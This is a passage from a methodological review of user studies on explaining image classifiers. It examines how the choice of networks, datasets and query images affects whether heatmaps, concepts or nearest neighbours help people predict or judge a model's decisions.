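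People's scores with synthetic images tended to fall as the networks became more accurate. This could mean that units in accurate networks are harder to understand, or that the method for generating the images still suits older networks better. People scored well above their ordinary ResNet-50 results when the synthetic images came from the robust ResNet-50, which shows how much training can affect the images. The results with photographs are better evidence about scale because they don't depend on the settings used to generate images. Photographs also helped people more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both.

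### Six vision transformers and two new tasks

In May 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin and colleagues, addressed several of these difficulties. It compared six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models of about ViT-B's size. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

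Comparing random features from different networks can be unfair, because one sample may happen to contain more simple patterns than another. Colin and colleagues therefore picked the features that mattered most to each network's decisions on the same 559 photographs, one for each broad category in ImageNet. The foundation models do not output ImageNet labels, so the researchers first trained a simple classifier on top of each frozen network. Participants thus saw features used for the same task in each network, although the foundation models' decisions partly depended on the added classifier.

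The localizability task is the one in which people clicked where they expected a feature to be active. Let $p$ be the share of pixels where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a spot of average activity. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

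If the average activity is higher than the activity at 60% of the pixels, a click on a spot more active than 90% of all pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875, or 87.5 out of 100.

Colin and colleagues call a score of 50 chance, but 50 is the score for clicking on a spot of average activity. Someone clicking at random would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, which is 45 in the example and usually lower for features confined to a small area. The shortfall lowers the scores of networks with such features, so it cannot explain why those networks came out ahead. A more serious concern is that people may simply click on the main object. The formula does not correct for this habit, which could favour networks trained on labels if their features sit on the labelled object more often.

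In the semanticity task, people described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A version of CLIP then measured how well each description matched image crops in which the feature was most active. The researchers call this plausibility, and mismatched descriptions and crops scored 0.19 on average. They also measured agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The 377 participants produced these typical scores:

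| Network | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

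ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement, so their own reports of how well they understood its features would have been misleading.

ViT-B still ranked ahead of the foundation models, and SigLIP still ranked last, when six other models were used instead of CLIP to grade descriptions. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a bias towards CLIP's own features. Colin and colleagues also retrained each sparse autoencoder from a new random start. Only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the features that reappeared changed no network's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and both networks trained on labels stayed ahead of the other four.

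These results are good evidence that the six networks differ, but weaker evidence that foundation models as a group are harder to understand, because only one network trained on labels was the same size as the foundation models. ViT-S, the other network trained on labels, scored 5.7 points below ViT-B on localizability and less than a point above CLIP and DINOv3. If another ViT-B trained on labels scored like ViT-S, most of the localizability gap to CLIP and DINOv3 would disappear.

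### Are capability and interpretability unrelated?

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's performance on visual tasks is "largely orthogonal" to how well people understand its features. They compared people's scores with the networks' performance on three tasks. The correlation between plausibility and ImageNet accuracy was −0.60, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.209).

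With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.60 runs from −0.95 to +0.4, which includes a severe trade-off, no relationship and a moderate benefit. A study would need about 20 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.60.

The other results do not clearly show a correlation of zero either. For ImageNet accuracy and for segmentation, in which a network marks what each part of an image shows, all six correlations with people's scores were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These correlations are not independent evidence, because they all came from the same six networks. On a third task, deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero.

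Colin and colleagues did not detect a relationship, but their data do not support the stronger term "orthogonal". They acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power. They have better evidence against a strict trade-off, because DINOv3 was among the most capable networks and still scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. The nine-network study also found no relationship between ImageNet accuracy and people's scores with photographs, although nine networks is still a small sample.

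One property was strongly related to people's scores. People scored higher on networks whose features were active in small, confined areas, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. Colin and colleagues tested many properties, so a few chance findings are likely, but a correlation of 0.99 would still be surprising. The correlation does not prove that confined features cause better understanding, since the six networks also differ in how they were trained.

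Neither comparison asked participants to predict a label, so both leave open whether the decisions of larger or newer classifiers are easier to predict.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. There appears to be no published study in which people predict the answers of a current model of this kind. The closest experiment is from 2018 and used a much simpler system.

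In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well 280 online workers could predict a model that answered questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the rest for the test. Some workers predicted the model's exact answer, while others predicted only whether it would be right.

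Workers predicted 21.27% of the model's exact answers without feedback during practice and 51.11% with it. Some of that gain required little insight, because always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. But workers with feedback scored almost 20 points higher than that, so they must have learned something about how the model's answers varied with the image. For example, they discovered that the model was bad at counting and based its count of people on the general layout of the scene. Feedback also raised their accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right, from 62.66% to 75.75%.

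Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM heatmaps, maps of the image regions and words the model weighted most heavily, and charts of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. None made a significant difference to either task. People learned more from examples of the model's behaviour than from any of these explanations.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reported results more favourable to explanations. Participants predicted whether a system would answer correctly, and explanations improved their predictions on the questions it got wrong. As with Yang and colleagues' explanations, though, participants may have improved on those questions because the explanations made them doubt every answer more.

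In more recent studies, people judge a model's answers rather than predict them. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) showed participants a question, a model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, as if they were blind users relying on an assistant. Participants judged whether the answer was correct. Some also saw a score that combined how well the explanation matched the image with how well it ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, the score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. A random score did not help as much, so the information in the score mattered. However, the study left out "unsure" responses, so the groups may have been compared on different mixes of easy and hard questions. The models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, which is now far behind the best models.

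*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 students for a counterfactual simulation study of a language model's yes-or-no answers. A similar study could use images, but open-ended answers would be harder to score. With a fixed list of labels, a prediction is either right or wrong. If the model instead replies "a brown hunting dog" and the participant predicted "a hound", someone has to decide whether the two match, and there is no obvious guessing rate.

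Researchers have instead used models to predict what other models will do. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to predict, from the image and question alone, when a larger one would fail and how. When two large models both got a question wrong, they failed for the same reason in up to 71% to 76% of cases. People might also be able to learn such regular errors, but a program can pick up patterns that people would miss.

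Models do not always predict their own performance well. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models how much their accuracy would fall as images became blurred, crowded or partly covered. The average fall in other models usually predicted a model's fall better than its own forecast did. Forecasts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra were much better than those from the open models, and nearly as accurate as that average.

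*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from images and checked whether eight models' written explanations mentioned the objects that most affected their answers. Explanations written after the answer did better than reasoning written before it. The test measures whether an explanation contains the right information, but not whether a person could use it to predict the model's next answer. The paper leaves larger human audits to future work.

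## Choosing the datasets

A classifier can learn only from cues in its training images, so the choice of dataset partly determines what there is to understand about its decisions. The dataset also affects how well people can guess those decisions before they see any explanation.

### What a dataset determines

If the study of two hound breeds had used cats and teapots instead, the classifier would have made almost no mistakes, and anyone could have predicted its decisions by naming the object. Participants' accuracy without a heatmap would have been near 100%, so a heatmap could not have improved it much. With two unfamiliar kinds of leaf, participants would have had to learn the categories and how the classifier behaves at the same time. With two nearly identical sparrow species from the CUB dataset, the heatmap might have highlighted the same part of both birds.

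The number of possible answers also matters. If the team kept all 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs, random guesses would be right less than 1% of the time instead of 50%, but participants could hardly remember how the classifier treats each breed after a few minutes of study.

The photographs determine which shortcuts a classifier can use. If owners photographed the basset hounds at home and a kennel club photographed the bloodhounds at shows, the classifier could separate the breeds by their surroundings. People might find its decisions easy to predict once a heatmap highlighted a sofa.

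Existing datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once. In the user study in *ProDG* (2026), participants picked which of two explanations better matched an image. The paper reports lower accuracy on CUB than on ImageNet and attributes this to how similar bird species look. That is plausible, but most people also know less about birds than about everyday objects. Each participant also saw only three images from each dataset, so a few hard photographs could have caused the difference.

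### Six heatmap methods on three datasets

The most direct evidence that the dataset matters comes from the husky, leaf and fox experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed responses from 723: 242 for huskies and wolves, 240 for leaves and 241 for foxes. The rest had failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, or test items that repeated a photograph while its answer was still on the screen.

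Each dataset was meant to represent a different reason for wanting an explanation. The husky and wolf classifier relied on backgrounds, so participants had a bias to discover. The leaves represented problems in which a network may have found a strategy that lay people don't know. The foxes represented the mistakes of a good general classifier. They came from ImageNet, on which an earlier study had found heatmaps unhelpful.

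Each participant saw one dataset in one of eight conditions: no explanation, a heatmap that ignored the model, or one of six heatmap methods. The procedure had three rounds:

1. The participant studied five photographs with the classifier's decisions and, in most conditions, heatmaps.
2. The participant predicted the decisions for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The five studied examples stayed available, so that a poor memory would not lower the score.
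3. The next round began with five more examples, which made 15 by the end.

Four of the six methods use the model's sensitivity to each pixel. Saliency, the simplest, shows these sensitivities unchanged. Gradient × Input multiplies them by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients adds them up as the image changes from black to the real photograph, and SmoothGrad averages them over 80 noisy copies of the image. The other two methods are Grad-CAM, which produces coarse blobs, and Occlusion, which covers the image one patch at a time.

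The table gives Utility, the accuracy with heatmaps divided by the accuracy without them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Kit fox and red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without heatmaps, by round | 55.7%, 66.2%, 62.9% | 70.1%, 76.8%, 78.6% | 58.8%, 62.2%, 58.8% |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
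| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The choice of dataset can change a study's conclusion. Colin and colleagues could have recommended Grad-CAM if they had tested only images of huskies and wolves, or concluded that heatmaps are useless if they had tested only images of foxes.

Grad-CAM's advantage with huskies and wolves stayed at about 20 percentage points throughout the rounds. But with leaves, Saliency's advantage fell from 13.1 points after five examples to 3.8 after 15, mainly because people without heatmaps caught up. Heatmaps may therefore have helped people learn about the leaves faster without raising the level they would eventually reach.

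Saliency tied for last place on the husky and wolf images and for first place on the leaf images. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the cue. Saliency breaks a large cue, such as a background, into scattered dots, whereas Grad-CAM marks it as one area. Thin cues, such as leaf veins and edges, suit Saliency but are too fine for Grad-CAM's blobs.

This account fits the results for huskies and wolves well, but the leaf results add little support. Participants with Saliency were right only about two percentage points more often than those with Grad-CAM. With 30 people per group and 21 questions each, the margin of error from chance alone is about four points. The leaf results therefore don't show that Saliency works better than Grad-CAM, even though Saliency beat the baseline significantly and Grad-CAM did not.

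### Do heatmaps fail because they show where but not what?

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why heatmaps might have failed with the foxes. The first was that the heatmaps were unfaithful to the model. They tested this by removing the pixels each heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the label's score fell, and found no pattern that would explain the failure. The second was that the heatmaps were too complicated. They used the size of a compressed image file as a rough measure of complexity, but this did not distinguish the fox heatmaps either.

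The choice of dataset also matters because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the classifier uses the background to tell a husky from a wolf, a highlighted patch of snow almost explains the decision. But if it has to distinguish two foxes and the heatmaps highlight the ears on both, it is still unclear which property of the ears matters.

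To test this idea, they cut out the patches that each method ranked as most important and measured how similar the patches from the two categories looked. They used LPIPS, which relies on a neural network to approximate people's judgements of visual difference. Higher scores here mean the patches look more alike. Scores for the six methods ranged from 0.241 to 0.309 for huskies and wolves, 0.277 to 0.440 for leaves, and 0.378 to 0.410 for foxes. Across all 18 combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between similarity and Utility is −0.75, calculated here from the published figures.

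That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it comes from differences between only three datasets, which also differed in their classifiers and kinds of photographs. Any property that was highest for foxes and lowest for huskies would correlate with Utility in the same way.

The correlation within each dataset is −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. With six methods, only the first is statistically significant, and it may show only that people learned more from heatmaps that highlighted the right cue. Snow and grass look less alike than two dogs' faces, so a method that correctly highlights the background will get a low similarity score.

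Colin and colleagues also suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. Their leaf results are evidence against a fixed limit, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every score for the foxes, and still helped people significantly.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) later tested the idea more directly. It introduced an explanation meant to show both where in an image the classifier found evidence for its label and what that evidence was. The method collects small crops from images that the classifier gave the same label, then searches for patterns of network activity that recur across them. Participants see the crops that express each pattern most strongly, along with a heatmap of where the pattern occurs. For the label "chain saw", the patterns corresponded to features such as the engine, the blade and the operator's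 jeans.

CRAFT did not help people predict the classifier's decisions about foxes either. Fel and colleagues tested it on the same three datasets and found a Utility of 1.53 for huskies and wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes. By the last round, people with CRAFT predicted 49.4% of the fox decisions correctly, compared with 58.8% for people without explanations. If heatmaps had failed with the foxes because they did not show what the classifier saw, CRAFT should have helped especially with that dataset.

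Defenders of the "what" hypothesis could reply that a crop of a fox's ear doesn't show which property of the ear matters either. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since defenders could say that any failed explanation left out the "what". In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers another possibility, that the problem lies in the networks. If a classifier uses cues unlike those people use, a better display may not be enough, and researchers may have to train the classifier to reason more like people.

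### What the fox pair can show about ImageNet

Another, simpler reason to be careful with the foxes is that ImageNet's "kit fox" label is unreliable. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check the 13,450 validation photographs of wild animals. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, far more than the organisers' own check of ImageNet had suggested. Of the "kit fox" labels, 92% were wrong, and the mislabelled photographs showed young foxes of other species.

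If the photographs in the fox experiment had the same problem, its apparent balance of right and wrong decisions was inaccurate. When ResNet-50 classifies a red fox cub as "red fox" but the image's ImageNet label is "kit fox", the decision counts as an error even though the species is correct. A participant who recognised the animal would then predict the "error" correctly without understanding anything about the model.

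The classifier may also have learned ImageNet's mistake. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that correcting ImageNet's labels improved the measured accuracy of ordinary trained classifiers less than that of vision-language models, which suggests that the trained classifiers follow the original labels more closely. ResNet-50 could therefore have learned, at least in part, to separate cubs from adults. Cubs and adults differ in their overall proportions, which neither a heatmap on the ears nor a crop of the snout would show. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would explain why heatmaps and CRAFT both failed.

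The fox result is therefore good evidence that these explanations did not help people predict one confusing choice, but weak evidence about ImageNet's other categories. Other studies also give reason to doubt that such explanations help more broadly. Shen and Huang used photographs from across ImageNet and also found no benefit from heatmaps, although their participants had a different task.

Reusing the same pair of classes does not guarantee the same test. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) followed Colin and colleagues' protocol with 465 participants. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 84% to 89% of the model's decisions on fox photographs, compared with 59% to 62% in the original study. Participants could score that high just by naming the fox in each photograph if most of the decisions they saw were correct, so the mix of photographs had probably changed.

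CRAFT's Utility on huskies and wolves changed even more, falling from 1.53 in Fel and colleagues' study to 0.89 in Geng and colleagues' study. The later study showed CRAFT's regions as plain boxes and reran every method on its own version of the dataset, and either change could have contributed to the drop. A method's score on "husky and wolf" means little unless other researchers can obtain the same photographs, classifier and display.

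Geng and colleagues could not reuse the leaves dataset because it was no longer available, so they replaced it with otters and beavers, which most people can already tell apart. Participants without explanations averaged 89%, so even a perfect score would have given a Utility of only 1.12. The new method, VisionLogic, reached 1.10, but its advantage over having no explanation was not statistically significant. Because the animals were familiar, the result is little evidence of whether explanations can teach people an unfamiliar strategy, which was the original question.

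### Reducing many classes to two

Colin and colleagues used two categories in every experiment because more would have put a greater load on participants. They argue in a footnote that this loses no generality, since researchers can turn any problem with more classes into a choice between a target class and everything else.

This is correct as a statement about classifiers. If someone can answer "Is it label $k$?" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they know the decision. It does not follow that one such question can stand in for the other 999. The fox experiment also asked something narrower, namely which of two named labels the classifier chose. ImageNet's labels form

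$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

such pairs, and it tested one of them.

The choice of pair determines which features can affect the answer. Pointed ears and a bushy tail presumably raise the scores for both foxes, so they do little to decide between them, but they would matter a lot in a choice between a red fox and a beaver. Someone could therefore know why the classifier prefers "red fox" to almost every other label and still fail a test that uses the two foxes.

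Asking about one target class versus all others does not remove this problem. If the hound team drew photographs evenly from all of ImageNet, a participant who always answered "not a basset hound" would match about 99.9% of an accurate classifier's decisions. The team could make half the photographs basset hounds, but it would still have to choose the other half, and that choice would determine whether the task was hard (with bloodhounds, for example) or trivial (with teapots).

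Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy on longer lists. Suppose that, for any two similar breeds, a participant has a 95% chance of correctly predicting which one the classifier prefers. To name the classifier's choice among ten such breeds, the participant must correctly compare that breed with each of the other nine. If errors on the nine comparisons are independent, the probability of getting them all right is $0.95^9$, or about 63%.

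Restricting the labels can also hide some of the classifier's mistakes. If ResNet-50 labels a red fox "coyote", researchers who study only two kinds of fox must either leave out that photograph or make the classifier choose between the two fox labels. Either way, participants never learn that it confuses foxes with coyotes. None of this affects the husky and wolf experiment, whose classifier had only two labels to begin with.

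There are good practical reasons for using few options. The test by Colin and colleagues took five to eight minutes, which would not be enough to teach anyone 1,000 labels. But a study with one pair of classes can support a conclusion only about that pair, so it is sensible to test several pairs, some similar and some not, and report how much the results vary.

### When the explanation comes from another dataset

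Some explanations depend on a dataset that neither the classifier nor the participants would otherwise use. To explain a decision in words such as "bed" or "grass", researchers often run the trained classifier on a probe dataset, in which people have already labelled such concepts. They then look for the concepts that tend to accompany each decision.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the probe dataset affects explanations. They took a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice using the same methods, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal.

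The explanations often had little in common. For the label "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method names each unit in the network after the concept it responds to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

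This result more likely comes from differences in what the two collections contain than from units that respond to several unrelated things, since only seven of the 69 units responded strongly to both of their concepts. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked how well each probe dataset could represent the classifier. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on only the probe dataset's images to copy the original decisions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of those decisions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images, though few datasets have the necessary labels.

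These findings matter for user studies because two research teams could give participants different accounts of the same classifier and blame the difference in scores on the method. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a study with people, but it compared types of explanation, not the two probe datasets. It is still unknown whether people given the Pascal explanations would predict worse.

The 125 online participants saw photographs of scenes and had to identify which of four labels the classifier had chosen, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some received explanations that added and subtracted points for 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see, and the display calculated each label's total. Others saw ten example images for each label instead.

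| | Share of the concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Accuracy at identifying the classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Participants took more time with longer lists of concepts and missed more of the concepts that were present. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% chose the longest option, which had 64. By comparison, Concept Bottleneck models for CUB use 112 concepts.

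The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The 4.8-point gap between eight concepts and example images has a margin of error of about 15 points, so either could be substantially better than the other. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the ticks, counting the label with the highest total as the participant's answer. They also kept only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the classifier's choice. The 64.8% therefore measures how well people recognised objects, and a participant could have achieved it without learning anything that would help with a photograph shown without an explanation.

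### Why birds remain a default

Researchers who want familiar categories usually use ImageNet, because participants already know what objects such as teapots look like. However, participants can also answer many of the questions from prior knowledge. Fine-grained datasets such as CUB reduce this problem, since few people can name 200 bird species, but participants may struggle to see any difference between the species.

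*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares networks' heatmaps with recordings of where people look, gives two other reasons for using CUB. Many earlier studies used it, and its species differ in small, local details, which should draw people's gaze to similar places. The 25 people recorded had no special knowledge of birds, and where they looked may have depended on which species appeared together.

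CUB's labelled attributes are another reason for its use. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls it the principal benchmark for concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes such as wing colour and then choose a label from those predictions alone. But the version most researchers use gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A photograph of a bird facing away from the camera can therefore be labelled "striped chest" even though the chest isn't visible.

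*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) kept only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible, so that participants could fairly check the explanations. This also removed the harder photographs, on which a birdwatcher might most want help. In a pilot, 14 participants identified 73% of the birds unaided and 82% when they saw the model's label, which left some room for explanations to improve accuracy.

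Birds remain the standard choice even when a study does not need a particular classifier. For example, in *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to try heatmap, concept and prototype explanations, both in fixed form and with interactive features such as a slider that hides the less important parts. They chose birds over everyday objects so that they could compare people with different levels of expertise, and recruited some participants through birding groups.

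All the photographs came from CUB, and the researchers designed the mock-up explanations by hand. Participants preferred displays that named a bird part when they pointed at it, which is useful for designing such tools. However, they did not have to predict a classifier's decisions, so the study cannot show whether the interactive displays would help them do so, either with birds or with other subjects.

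## Choosing the images

After choosing its network and dataset, the hound team has to pick 20 query images. Suppose most of its photographs are clear portraits that the classifier labels with high confidence, and a few show puppies or dogs half hidden behind a sofa. Heatmaps might help participants a lot with those few photographs but not with the portraits, so whether the team reports a benefit could depend on how it samples the images.

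### Six rules

| Rule | What the hound team would do | What the score then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Take any 20 test photographs with either label | Ordinary use, with few errors |
| Equal right and wrong decisions | Take ten of each | A mix in which knowing dogs helps less |
| Strata by confidence | Sort the photographs into bands by the classifier's confidence and take some from each | Each band separately, or an average that depends on how many came from each |
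| Extreme activations | For a test of one feature, take the photographs that activate it most and least | The two ends of the feature's range |
| Adversarial images | Change the pixels of a photograph slightly until the classifier gives a wrong label | Errors that someone has caused on purpose |
| Hand selection | Take photographs that look suitable | Whatever the team thought worth showing |

Every rule except the random draw produces a mix that differs from ordinary use. If a share $r_b$ of ordinary photographs belongs to group $b$, and an explanation changes people's accuracy on that group by $g_b$ points, its effect in ordinary use is

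$$G = \sum_b r_b\,g_b$$

Suppose an explanation lowers people's scores by 2 points on easy images and raises them by 15 on hard ones. If half the test images are easy, the average effect is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 15 = +6.5 points. If 90% of ordinary images are easy, the average effect in ordinary use is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 15 = −0.3 points. The explanation lowers the average score once easy images make up more than 15/17 of the total, or about 88%. A team that reported only the 6.5 points would be recommending a tool that makes most users slightly worse off, although it would help someone who reviews only hard cases.

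### How one study drew 450 images

Nguyen and colleagues combined most of these rules. Their 320 lay participants saw images with ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and judged whether each label was right. About half judged ImageNet images and the rest judged images of dogs. In each half, one group saw no explanation, and the others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, PoolNet heatmaps (which ignore the classifier), Extremal Perturbation heatmaps, or nearest neighbours. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the label's score as high as possible. The nearest-neighbour display shows the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

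The researchers chose the images in five steps:

1. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, they removed 900 in greyscale and 897 that were too small. For the dog experiment, they also removed 71 dogs that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog, because people could reject those labels at a glance.
2. They sorted photographs into six bins by the classifier's confidence and whether it was right.
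3. They drew 50 photographs from each bin, which gave 300 natural photographs per dataset.
4. They turned 150 other photographs into adversarial images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Weaker changes often stopped fooling the classifier once the image was saved as a JPEG.
5. They picked ten obvious cases by hand as attention checks. They kept only participants who got all ten right on ImageNet, or at least eight on dogs.

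The supplement by Nguyen and colleagues gives the share of each bin in the original datasets:

| Bin | Confidence | Share of ImageNet photographs | Share of dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, classifier right | 0.8 or more | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Easy, classifier wrong | Below 0.3 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Medium, classifier right | 0.4 to 0.6 | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| Medium, classifier wrong | 0.4 to 0.6 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
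| Hard, classifier right | Below 0.3 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Hard, classifier wrong | 0.8 or more | 5.5% | 4.6% |

An image counts as hard here when the confidence score is misleading. Because every bin holds 50 photographs, labels with a confidence above 0.8 are right exactly half the time, as are labels with a confidence below 0.3. In the original ImageNet proportions, the high-confidence labels are right 92% of the time and the low-confidence ones 21% of the time. The even mix therefore removes nearly all the value of the confidence score, which was the only help the comparison group had.

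### The same answers under two mixes

The table shows people's accuracy on all 450 images and their estimated accuracy on natural photographs in the original proportions. Some of the estimates are new calculations from the published accuracy in each bin. The last two rows show what someone would score by giving the same answer every time.

| | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, original proportions | Dogs, all images | Dogs, original proportions |
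|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 84.8% | 61.7% | 76.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 88.8% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 88.0% | 56.7% | 76.0% |
| PoolNet | 72.1% | 86.9% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 88.2% | 57.2% | 82.9% |
| Accepting every label | 33.3% | 77.7% | 33.3% | 82.5% |
| Rejecting every label | 66.7% | 22.3% | 66.7% | 17.5% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's advantage over the confidence score alone grows from 0.1 points to 4.0. Only the first figure includes adversarial images, but excluding them explains little of the change. On the 300 natural photographs, with every bin weighted equally, the advantage is only 0.7 points.

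Nearly all of the four-point gain comes from one bin, the easy photographs that the classifier got right. People with Grad-CAM answered correctly on 98.0% of these and people without it on 92.2%, which is consistent with two wrong answers out of 101 and eight out of 103. Reweighting makes each of those answers count four times as much as in the even mix. The margin of error on the gain is about 4.4 points, even before allowing for differences between participants, so the gain could be due to chance. PoolNet's heatmaps, which don't use the classifier, produced about half of the gain.

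The dog results for nearest neighbours reverse when the images are in their original proportions. On all 450 images, people shown either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. In the original proportions, people shown nearest neighbours did best, scoring 6.4 points above the confidence-only group, with a margin of error of about five points.

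Seeing three similar dogs probably made people more willing to accept a label. On the natural dog photographs, they accepted 73.4% of labels when shown nearest neighbours and 66.7% when shown only the confidence score. Two thirds of the labels in the full set were wrong, so accepting more of them lowered people's scores. In the original proportions, 82.5% of the labels were right, so accepting more of them raised people's scores.

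Neither dog result is good evidence that an explanation helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. On the full set, someone who rejected every label would have beaten every group. In the original proportions, someone who accepted every label would have beaten every group except the one shown nearest neighbours, which scored 0.4 points higher. The 300 natural photographs with equal bins are more informative, because always accepting or always rejecting scores 50% there. All five groups scored between 55.7% and 58.9%, so these lay participants could barely judge dog breeds, whatever they were shown. On ImageNet, every group did better than either strategy under both mixes.

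Adversarial dog images widened the differences between groups. The published averages imply that people shown only the confidence score rejected roughly 68% of the wrong labels on these images, compared with roughly 58% for people shown nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues note that the attack usually pushed the classifier towards a similar breed, such as from a collie to a Shetland sheepdog. To someone who can't tell the two breeds apart, three photographs of Shetland sheepdogs next to a collie seem to confirm the wrong label.

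### The photographs that fell between the bins

The bins leave out photographs for which the classifier's confidence was from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8. These make up 20% of the filtered ImageNet photographs and 22% of the dog photographs, though Nguyen and colleagues consider them too few to matter. The classifier was right on 77.7% of the ImageNet photographs in the bins, compared with 73.3% of the full validation set.

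This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that people who see heatmaps do worse than the AI alone on dogs but better on ImageNet. "AI alone" means a program that accepts a label whenever the confidence is above a fixed cutoff. It scored 80.8% on ImageNet and 81.1% on dogs, but the researchers scored it on the full datasets, including photographs that people never judged. On the photographs in the bins, the program gets every easy one right and every hard one wrong. If it got half of the medium ones right, it would score about 84% on both datasets.

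By that estimate, people with only the confidence score did about as well as the program on ImageNet, whereas in the published comparison they did four points better. On dogs, even the nearest-neighbour group would do slightly worse than the program, although it did better in the published comparison. The estimate is rough, but it compares people and the program on the same images.

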